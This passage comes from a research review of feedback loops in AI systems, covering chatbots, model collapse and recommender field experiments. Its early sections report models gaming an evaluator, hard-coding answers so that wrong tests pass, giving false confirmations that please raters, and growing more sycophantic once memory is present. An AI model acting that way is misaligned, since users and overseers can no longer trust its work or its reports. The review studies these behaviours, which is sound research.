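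The training also used user ratings as its only reward, whereas companies such as OpenAI combine several signals. An accuracy check with access to the booking tool's error would penalise a false confirmation directly. Adding safety data did not work, which suggests that extra signals have to cover the situations where harm occurs, but the experiment did not test a full mixture of signals like the ones those companies use.

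### Adapting without retraining

A chatbot can also adapt within a single task by revising its output after each reaction. Pan and co-authors (2024) described how this can lead to in-context reward hacking, in which repeated revisions gradually produce harmful side effects. For example, a chatbot that rewrites a post to attract more replies might make each draft angrier than the last.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied this drift with essays. One language model wrote an essay, another judged it against a set of written criteria, and the first revised it in response. This judge had access to earlier drafts, while human judges and a separate model each saw one essay at a time. If the first judge's scores rise and the human scores don't rise similarly, the revisions are exploiting the judge instead of improving the essay. GPT-4 showed less of this exploitation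 than the older GPT-3.5. The exploitation was strongest when the writer and the judge saw the same history, and giving them different histories reduced it for GPT-3.5.

More capable models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect tests for their code. The models could change the code but not the tests, so the only way to satisfy a wrong test was to make the program wrong. If a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5, a model might add a special case that returns 5. *COBALT* reports a considerable number of these workarounds even with the latest models it tested. This drift normally ends with the task, unless memory carries it into later conversations.

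### Conversation history and memory

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of conversation history with real users. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each. Each person's whole conversation stayed in the chatbot's context.

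The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts in which the person asking might be at fault. Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversations, with a memory profile based on those conversations, and with artificial conversations unrelated to any student. Another model checked whether each answer indicated that the person had done something wrong. An answer that indicated no wrongdoing counted as agreement.

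Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, but the students' full conversations raised its agreement by 25%. Neither form of history significantly changed GPT 5.1's agreement. The artificial conversations also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the increase therefore comes from having any long history, rather than from information about the user.

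Jain and colleagues also asked participants how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred those views at least somewhat accurately for 45% of participants, and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71%. Including a participant's history raised these ratings by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred the participant's views accurately.

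This experiment tests one step of the feedback loop, the effect of past conversations on the next answer. Every model except GPT 4.1 Mini received conversations produced by a different chatbot. The design cannot show whether a more agreeable answer leads the user to reveal stronger opinions, which would make later answers more agreeable still.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test how memory affects a model's answers. One of them, *PersistBench*, pairs objective questions with stored memories that contain false or extreme beliefs, without asking the model to take the user's side. It distinguishes agreement with a stated belief, flattery of the user's identity, and deference to someone who claims to be an expert.

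*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with giving a model the earlier chat, and found that the memory systems generally caused more sycophancy. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from conversations. One plausible explanation is that this step keeps the user's claims and drops the chatbot's objections. If someone insists that a diet cures diabetes and the chatbot disagrees, the stored note might record only the belief. Consistent with this explanation, the paper proposes including the chatbot's side of the conversation when extracting memories, or storing a summary of the whole exchange. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern in the study by Jain and colleagues, so the effect of a memory system depends on the model.

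## Laboratory retraining on machine-generated data

A new model may learn from text that earlier models generated, as well as from user feedback. Doing this repeatedly can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. To study this effect, researchers train a model, generate data from it, train a second model on those data, and continue for several generations.

### How rare cases disappear

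Suppose a collection of 100 recipes includes two for a rare dish. A very simple model learns only the share of each kind of recipe, 2% and 98%, and generates 100 new recipes, picking the kind of each at random with those probabilities. On average, the new set includes two recipes for the rare dish, but by chance it may include five, one or none. The probability of none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In that case, a second model trained only on the new set estimates the dish's share as zero and never generates a recipe for it, and neither does any later model trained only on the previous model's recipes.

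If the dish survives, the next generation starts from whatever share chance produced, and the dish faces a similar risk of disappearing. It has vanished in 28% of runs by the second generation, in just over half by the fifth, and in about 70% by the tenth. Every run eventually ends with a single kind of recipe. The rare dish disappears in 98% of runs and takes over the collection in the other 2%. Its average share across runs stays at 2% throughout, so the loss is not visible in the average.

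A category with probability q goes unsampled in M draws with probability (1 − q)^M. With 10,000 recipes, 200 of them for the rare dish, the chance of losing that dish in one generation is negligible. But a dish with only two recipes among the 10,000 has a 14% chance of being lost, so a larger collection can still lose dishes, though rarer ones.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, treat sampling error as the main cause of collapse. The other two causes they identify are models too simple to represent the data and training procedures that fit it imperfectly. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

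### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For each block, the model wrote the next 64 tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the next generation of the model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

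Models were evaluated by their perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 corresponds to an even choice among 34 possible next tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any real articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, the increase was minor.

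Later generations also produced more text that the first model rated as probable, along with some passages it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled.

Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning, so the experiment shows damage but not total failure. The researchers' use of beam search to generate text may have contributed to the damage. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling from all plausible ones, so it tends to leave out unusual text even before sampling error has any effect.

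### Replacing data or accumulating them

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to all earlier data. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was machine-generated.

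Error on the original kind of story rose from generation to generation with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, a control experiment used purely synthetic data that grew at the same rate. Error still rose, though more slowly, which indicates that keeping the original stories matters as well as the amount of data.

They also explain the difference mathematically for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation adds noise to the data. With replacement, the noise from every round carries over in full, so after n rounds the squared error is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the pool when added, so their noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. Because the sum 1 + 1/4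 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model.

The last column below gives an approximate comparison with the same total amount of real data. The approximation assumes that each round supplies many more examples than the model has inputs.

| Round | Error with replacement | Error with accumulation | Error with equally many real data |
|---|---|---|---|
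| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Much of the dispute over model collapse is about which comparison should define it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit, and it does not when data accumulates across rounds. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead defines collapse as error significantly above what the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition, a model trained on accumulated data has collapsed by round 10, when its error is about 15 times that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

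*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called it collapse because the error had risen, and the other said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

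Accumulation describes how companies pre-train large language models better than replacement does. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer worked on both papers, so they are not independent assessments, but the point about deletion is hard to dispute. Companies do filter and sample the web instead of using all of it, and for that case Schaeffer and colleagues report, without a proof, that error seems to stabilise. Accumulation fits other kinds of training less well. A recommender that trains continually on recent logs is closer to replacement, but its new data are real people's responses, so it loses information mainly about items it does not show.

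Later work has not settled how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a case closer to web scraping, where new human data keep arriving but nobody can tell them from generated data. It concludes that collapse is avoidable even as the real share shrinks towards zero, but only for the simple task of estimating a bell curve. This fits Hardt's result, in which human-written text acts as a stable signal.

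Bounded average error does not protect rare cases. In the recipe example, accumulation keeps the two original recipes in the pool, so the dish cannot vanish, but its share can shrink. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar effect in image generators trained on photographs of faces. With replacement, the generators ended up producing essentially one face. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared, and error kept rising slowly.

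Schaeffer and colleagues likewise expect no catastrophic failure from pre-training on web data, but they expect some rare material to be lost, at an unknown rate. A second paper titled *Position* (2026) argues that this loss would most harm speakers of languages and dialects with little text online. Their writing is already rare in the training data, and collecting more is expensive.

### When a model's biases grow through its outputs

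Rare cases can also disappear because a model systematically favours common ones. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. Two thirds of the training labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label will tag every such photograph "nurse", and if people post these tags online, the next training set will contain a larger share of "nurse" labels. A model that samples its labels will choose "nurse" two thirds of the time and leave the proportion unchanged.

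In their model, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model to a growing dataset. Suppose that training never makes a model more than δ more biased than its data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias then never exceeds the original human bias by more than

δ × (m + k)/m

If the model's excess bias settles at b, the model-labelled share of the data, k/(m + k), has that same excess. The data as a whole then have an excess of b × k/(m + k). Training adds at most δ, so b is at most b × k/(m + k) + δ. Solving for b gives the formula, b ≤ δ(m + k)/m. The limit is 5δ if models label 80% of new examples and 2δ if they label half.

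In the first experiment, half the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved by 1.6% because the dataset had grown tenfold.

The second experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the limit of 5δ, about 100 points, allowed any outcome. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time, or 95% when people labelled half the new images. In categories with a male majority, the model increasingly predicted "male".

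Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete sentences, with the model writing 80% of the new examples. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its text, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search increase exceeded the theoretical limit, probably because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone. Toxicity did not grow under either method, and with beam search it fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. The first model was already less toxic than its training data, and feedback widened that gap, which shows that feedback can amplify desirable tendencies as well as harmful ones.

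With beam search, training the model five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, cut the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model's perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, so this is hardly a practical remedy.

Chatbots usually sample their answers, which should limit such growth. But sampling limits it less if reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few phrasings, and this could help verbal habits spread from one released model to the next. A recommender that always shows its highest-scoring items also resembles the model that always writes "nurse".

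### The lock-in hypothesis

A chatbot can learn its users' beliefs from what they write, repeat those beliefs to them, and learn them again from users who have become more confident in them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop reduces the variety of people's beliefs and may entrench false ones.

The formal model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, all estimating an unknown number. Each user regularly receives new evidence, which is accurate on average but noisy. The chatbot combines the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. It gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ1, and each user gives the chatbot's confidence a weight of λ2. The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its belief is partly based on theirs, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their inflated confidence.

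With 100 users, each trip around the loop multiplies this recycled confidence by 100λ1λ2. If both weights are 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and beliefs converge to the truth. If both are 0.2, the factor is 4 and the recycled confidence grows exponentially. Genuine evidence arrives at a steady rate, so new evidence soon makes no difference and early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges to the truth if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1, and never does if it is higher.

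The proof helps explain the mechanism, but two of its features make lock-in look more likely or more harmful than it may be. First, it counts any final belief other than the exact truth as false. The average of 100 independent estimates is typically ten times closer to the truth than a single estimate, so the group might lock in a nearly correct belief. Second, the chatbot adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ1 would be 1/100 and lock-in would require λ2 to exceed 1, meaning people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that fact-checking and chatbot abilities that do not come from users could counteract the loop.

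Another simulation ran the feedback loop in text. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people, whose opinions came from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views according to an assigned level of trust. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, an evenly divided group ended up at about 0.9.

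The simulation is weak evidence about real chatbots. The authority read the opinions directly, so there was no retraining, and nobody received new evidence. One model also played every role, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's biases.

The third part of the study uses WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They scored diversity from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. Over time, diversity on these subjects fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

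The researchers then checked whether the trend in diversity changed slope abruptly when the website switched to a new model version. On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches, but at one switch, four of six measures showed no significant change. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity declined on all six measures in an analysis that controlled for user identity, but only two of the declines were significant.

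Qiu and colleagues reason that other influences usually change smoothly, so a sudden change in the trend suggests the new version caused it. But a new version can differ in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. If it handles certain requests better, for example, people may make more of them. The measure also records which subjects people raise, not what they believe about them. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they do not yet know why diversity dropped. They recommend randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run.

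### Search systems that favour machine-written text

Machine-written text can also gain an advantage before anyone trains on it, if search and recommendation systems rank it higher. Researchers test this by having a language model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then checking which version a search system ranks higher. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and co-authors with first showing that common neural search models favour the machine-written versions, an effect known as source bias. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) cites related findings for recommenders and for chatbots that look up documents before answering.

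Researchers disagree about why search models favour machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* attributes the bias to search models overrating text with low perplexity, which language models tend to write. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that perplexity did not explain the preference, and that the direction of the preference depended on the training data. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions and human-written passages, consistently produced a preference for machine-written text. Another human-written collection, NQ320K, produced a preference for human text, and a third had no consistent effect. *Relevance Supervision* suggests that a search model can learn to reward superficial features of machine-written text if the passages labelled relevant in its training set share those features.

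Source bias could enter a feedback loop through click logs, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a human-written article and a machine-written version are equally useful, and a search engine puts the machine-written one first in 60% of searches. Users click the first result 30% of the time and the second 10% of the time, whichever article it is. The machine-written version then gets clicks in 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22% of searches, and the human-written one in 18%. The machine-written version therefore receives 55% of the logged clicks, although users had no preference. If engineers train the next model on these clicks without correcting for position, it could learn to favour features of machine-written text.

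The experiments establish the first step for some search models, which rank machine-written pages higher. *Training-Induced Bias* also supports part of the last step, since fine-tuning on machine-written collections reliably strengthened this preference. The experiments do not establish that the intermediate steps, from ranking to clicks to retraining, amplify the bias on a live service. Real users might skip machine-written pages they find bland, and retraining on their clicks would then weaken the preference.

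## Field experiments on live recommenders

Field experiments, including A/B tests, use real users instead of simulated ones, and random assignment still lets researchers draw conclusions about cause. Most change what people see and measure how they respond. One recent experiment also tracked what the recommender showed people afterwards.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared, so it changed at most one video in a feed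 of about 400 a day.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. A reminder reached 18.5% of the boosted users and 2.3% of the control users. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the boost ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

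Two checks suggest that the boost caused the increase. About a third of the users never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and among them, app use did not differ between the two groups. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, was also the same in both groups.

The boosted group's averages include the four in five members who never received a reminder. If the whole difference came from people who saw a reminder because of the boost, seeing one raised their late-night use by 93% of the average. That average includes people who never used the app at night, but everyone who received a boosted reminder was already scrolling at the time. The increase relative to their own habits was therefore smaller, but still very large for a single video of under thirty seconds.

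The published margins of error appear to treat each user's eight days of data as independent. If every user behaved identically from day to day, the correct margins would be about 2.8 times as wide. The main effects would still be clearly distinguishable from chance, but smaller findings, such as shifts between categories of video, are less certain.

### Whether the recommender learned from the campaign

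Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. It has three steps:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimates some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely shows them any. Their logs therefore contain too little evidence to change the estimate.
2. The boost puts a celebrity video in the feed, and some of these users watch it.
3. The system revises its estimate of their tastes and keeps recommending related videos after the boost ends.

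This is the exposure problem from earlier sections, except that here the platform collected the missing responses by accident. To test the explanation, the researchers compared the two groups' feeds over the eight weeks after the campaign. Games made up about 4.07% of recommendations in the boosted group and 3.92% in the control group, a relative difference of 3.9%. Anime's share was 2.5% higher in the boosted group, and books' share was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign tended to gain more.

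The reminders might instead have worked as advertising, making people more interested in celebrities and similar entertainment. To distinguish the two explanations, Luo and colleagues calculated the share of recommended videos that people played in each category. Advertising should raise this share most in categories related to celebrities. But it rose in almost all categories, with no significant link to how closely they were related to celebrity videos. The researchers conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category.

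That test weakens the advertising explanation but does not rule it out. A link that is not statistically significant may still exist, and finding one significant and one non-significant link does not show that the two differ. The feeds also only partly fit the proposed mechanism. Celebrity entertainment gained only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than games, and music lost share even though many of the celebrities were singers.

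If the explanation is right, the changes should also be largest among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system would be least certain about them. Estimated gains in celebrity recommendations were largest in the two groups with moderately high exposure, at 1.1% and 1.7%, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so this pattern adds little support.

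Novelty and persuasion are less plausible explanations, since both should fade quickly and neither would obviously change the mix of categories. A habit of staying up late is harder to rule out. The platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, so people who began watching later at night would see more of whatever it ranks highly at that hour, even if its estimate of their tastes stayed the same. Luo and colleagues reply that habits should repeat existing viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of recommendations. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would be a better test.

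The most direct test would add a third group that received the boost but whose responses to the reminders never entered the training data. If use stayed high in that group, learning by the recommender could not be the main cause. Without such a group, the evidence that the campaign backfired is much stronger than the evidence that forced exploration was the reason.

Higher use also does not show whether people were better off. The recommender may have found videos they enjoyed more, but the campaign was meant to help them sleep, and the experiment did not measure sleep or well-being.

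### Podcasts and purchases

Experiments on diversity seem to have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they compared recommenders against different baselines. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed a two-week test on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. Everyone saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographics. The other group saw those most popular with users of their own age group, gender and country.

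Personalised suggestions raised the average number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%, from 0.077 to 0.099, mainly because more people tried a podcast. Among those who listened, individual diversity was 11.5% lower with personalisation, as measured by Shannon entropy, which is 0 if someone listens to one category and 0.69 if they split their listening evenly between two. People's listening also became less alike, with a 6% increase in a measure of how far each listener's mix of categories differs from the average mix.

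Personalisation attracted listeners who would otherwise have played nothing and who may have had narrower interests, so the 11.5% figure does not measure only the effect on individuals. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have listened under either system. The entropy of their listening also fell, by 0.07.

The test also affected listening in parts of the app where the suggestions were identical for both groups. Podcast streams from those parts rose by 10.5%, and the listening there was 3.3% less diverse. The researchers suggest that recommendations may influence people's preferences. A simpler possibility is that people found a podcast in the suggested row and later opened more episodes from their library.

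In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017; journal version 2019), Lee and Hosanagar tested recommendations on the Canadian website of a large retailer. One group of visitors saw products that people who bought the current item had also bought, another saw products that people who viewed it had also viewed, and the control group saw no recommendations. The data cover 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products over two weeks in 2013.

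Both recommenders made sales more concentrated. With purchase-based recommendations, the best-selling product subcategory received 5.6% of purchases, against 2.2% in the control group, and the top five received 14.5%, against 10.0%. Customers also combined more kinds of product, but often the same ones as other customers, as in the diversity paradox. The best-selling subcategory shared at least one customer with 61 other subcategories with purchase-based recommendations, compared with 43 without.

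Both recommenders increased the absolute sales of less popular products, but these products lost market share because sales of popular products grew by a larger percentage. For example, if a recommender raises a niche product's sales from 10 to 11 and a bestseller's from 100 to 130, the niche producer earns more, but the product's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%.

This test provides weak evidence about individual diversity. Only 2,019 people in the purchase-based group bought anything, and most of them bought a single item. The estimated changes in individual diversity were tiny, with increases in some product categories and decreases in others.

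Differences between the control groups help explain why the two experiments had different results. Spotify's control group saw the same popular podcasts as everyone else in their demographic group, so personalising the recommendations made people's listening less alike. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations that would point visitors to the same products. A service could therefore concentrate consumption by introducing recommendations, and later make users' consumption less alike by personalising them. The measures also differed, since Holtz and colleagues measured differences between listeners while Lee and Hosanagar measured the concentration of sales.

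Neither test shows how diversity changes as a system repeatedly learns from its own effects. Spotify fixed both sets of suggestions before the test began. The retailer recalculated which products were related every three days, but it used data from the whole site, where 77% of visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations. This diluted any feedback from the recommendations, which also had only two weeks to build up.

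### Political feeds and political attitudes

A feed can change substantially without changing users' opinions, so political experiments need to measure both the feed and the opinions. Academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and published results in 2023. One replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Others showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that neither reduction lowered polarisation.

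In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. This let them control the recommendations directly, which researchers auditing YouTube itself cannot do. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

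*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on X run without the company's cooperation. The 1,256 participants used a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension targeted posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down in one experiment and adding more of them in the other. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

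For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Because the researchers knew which feed each person had used before, they could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

| Experiment | Effect on what people saw | Effect on attitudes |
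|---|---|---|
| Meta: chronological feed | Substantially different political content | None detected |
| Meta: fewer like-minded sources or reshares | Less of the targeted content | No reduction in polarisation |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted recommendations | More partisan suggestions | No detectable short-term polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down | 91% less exposure to them | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party |
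| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts added | 23% more exposure to them | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | More conservative and activist posts, fewer from news outlets | More conservative views on policies and current events, but no change in party loyalty or hostility |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | Fewer activist posts, more from news outlets | None detected |

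A post's hostility may matter more than its political side. This would reconcile the results of Piccardi and colleagues with those of the Meta experiments, which changed the sources or order of posts but did not target hostility. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that reducing hostile posts had an effect of 2.1 degrees, which they compare to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the real effect could be close to zero.

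Participants also reported less anger and sadness when the extension moved hostile posts down, and more when it added hostile posts, but only in short surveys inside the feed. A survey after the experiment found no significant change in either emotion. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from the experiment, because it took place during a heated election campaign and its participants already saw a lot of political content.

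Moving hostile posts had no significant effect on visits, time spent or reposts. This suggests that a platform might reduce hostility at little commercial cost, although the experiment could have missed small losses. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. The researchers found significant effects on three of the ten outcomes they had specified in advance, which were polarisation, positive user experiences and active time.

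Gauthier and colleagues' results point to a feedback loop that does not depend on retraining. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm later followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Posts from newly followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so if the people who switched had returned to it, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

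People keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, so their feed still reflects its past recommendations after it is turned off. This could explain why turning an algorithm off had no detectable political effect on X or Meta's platforms. If so, experiments that only turn an algorithm off underestimate its total influence.

The asymmetry could also reflect differences between the two groups of users. The effect of switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people who had chosen the chronological feed, while the effect of switching it off comes from 3,759 who had been using X's default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it.

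### When both versions learn from the same data

An ordinary A/B test assumes that one group's treatment does not affect the other group. This assumption fails if both versions of a recommender train on responses from everyone in the test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a new version that promotes recently published content. Its users' responses also train the old version, which gets better at recommending recent content. The test then compares the new version with an old version already changed by the new one's data. Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, calls the resulting error symbiosis bias and reports evidence of it from a large test on a global recommender.

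The error can reverse the result of a test. In an invented example, version A recommends only established videos, and users click on 10% of its recommendations. Version B also tries out new videos, which lowers its click rate by 1 percentage point because many of them are poor. The good ones it finds add 3 points if all users have version B, and proportionally less if only some do. With version B for everyone, the click rate would be 10 − 1 + 3 = 12%.

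| How the company runs the versions | Click rate for A | Click rate for B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version alone, for everyone | 10.0% | 12.0% | B, by 2.0 points |
| Half the users each, shared data | 11.5% | 10.5% | A, by 1.0 point |
| Half the users each, separate data | 10.0% | 10.5% | B, by 0.5 points |
| B for 10% of users, separate data | 10.0% | 9.3% | A, by 0.7 points |

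With shared data and equal groups, what B finds by exploring adds 1.5 points for everyone, but only B's users see the poor videos. Version A therefore scores higher, and the company would reject B even though it works better for the whole service.

One published correction is to train each version only on its own users' responses, as in the third row. In the example, this identifies the right winner but understates B's advantage, because only half the users help B find good videos. If B receives just 10% of users, it finds too few good videos to make up for what it loses by searching, and the correction fails.

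Brennan calls this design a data-diverted experiment and also examines two alternatives. A cluster-randomised experiment assigns whole groups of users to the same version, which helps if users whose data most affect one another are in the same group. A user-corpus co-diverted experiment divides the catalogue as well as the users, so neither version can learn about the other's items. In simulations, all three designs reduced the bias somewhat, but each introduced new problems.

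The sleep-reminder experiment also involved shared data, and Luo and colleagues note that responses from the boosted group may have changed recommendations for the control group. They expect this spillover to be small because only a tenth of users received the boost. They also argue that it would make the two groups more alike, in which case the measured effects are underestimates.

The same model served both groups, so anything it learned about videos in general during retraining would have reached both. The lasting difference between the groups must therefore come mainly from things specific to each person, such as their viewing history, the system's estimate of their tastes, or their own habits. The experiment cannot show how much the campaign changed recommendations across the whole platform.

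### Slow effects and effects on whole populations

Even without shared training data, short experiments on small groups can miss effects that build up slowly. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, the comparison involving fewer hostile posts included 727 people, just enough to detect a change of about 2 degrees. Detecting a change of 0.2 degrees with the same confidence would take roughly 110 times as many people, or about 80,000. If a change of 0.2 degrees recurred every week and never wore off, it would exceed 10 degrees in a year. It might equally fade at once, and a one-week experiment could not show which happens. In an earlier report on the YouTube experiments, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that academic studies can detect only effects above a certain size.

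Short tests can also exaggerate lasting effects. Total use increased by about 2% during the sleep-reminder campaign, but the increase was less than half that in the following weeks, and eventually there was no detectable difference.

Some effects of a ranking change appear only when most users have it. Suppose a new ranking gives angry posts twice as many views. If 1% of users have it, the audience for an angry post grows by about 1%, and writers have little reason to change what they post. If everyone has it, the audience doubles, and more writers may write angry posts. This would change the posts available to everyone, including people who never click on the angry ones. A test on 1% of users would miss this effect because those users would see posts written for the old ranking.

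Experiments that change individual people's feeds also leave them surrounded by others whose feeds have not changed. Someone with a chronological feed still talks to friends with algorithmic feeds and reads news about posts that went viral. The null results from Meta are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a limited period had no large average effect on the attitudes measured, but they do not show what would have happened if Meta had changed everyone's feed or if the algorithm had never existed.

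Assigning whole regions or countries to different rankings would capture more of these effects, because writers and audiences in the same place would get the same ranking. But there are few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways. Content and conversations also cross borders, so the groups would not be completely separate.

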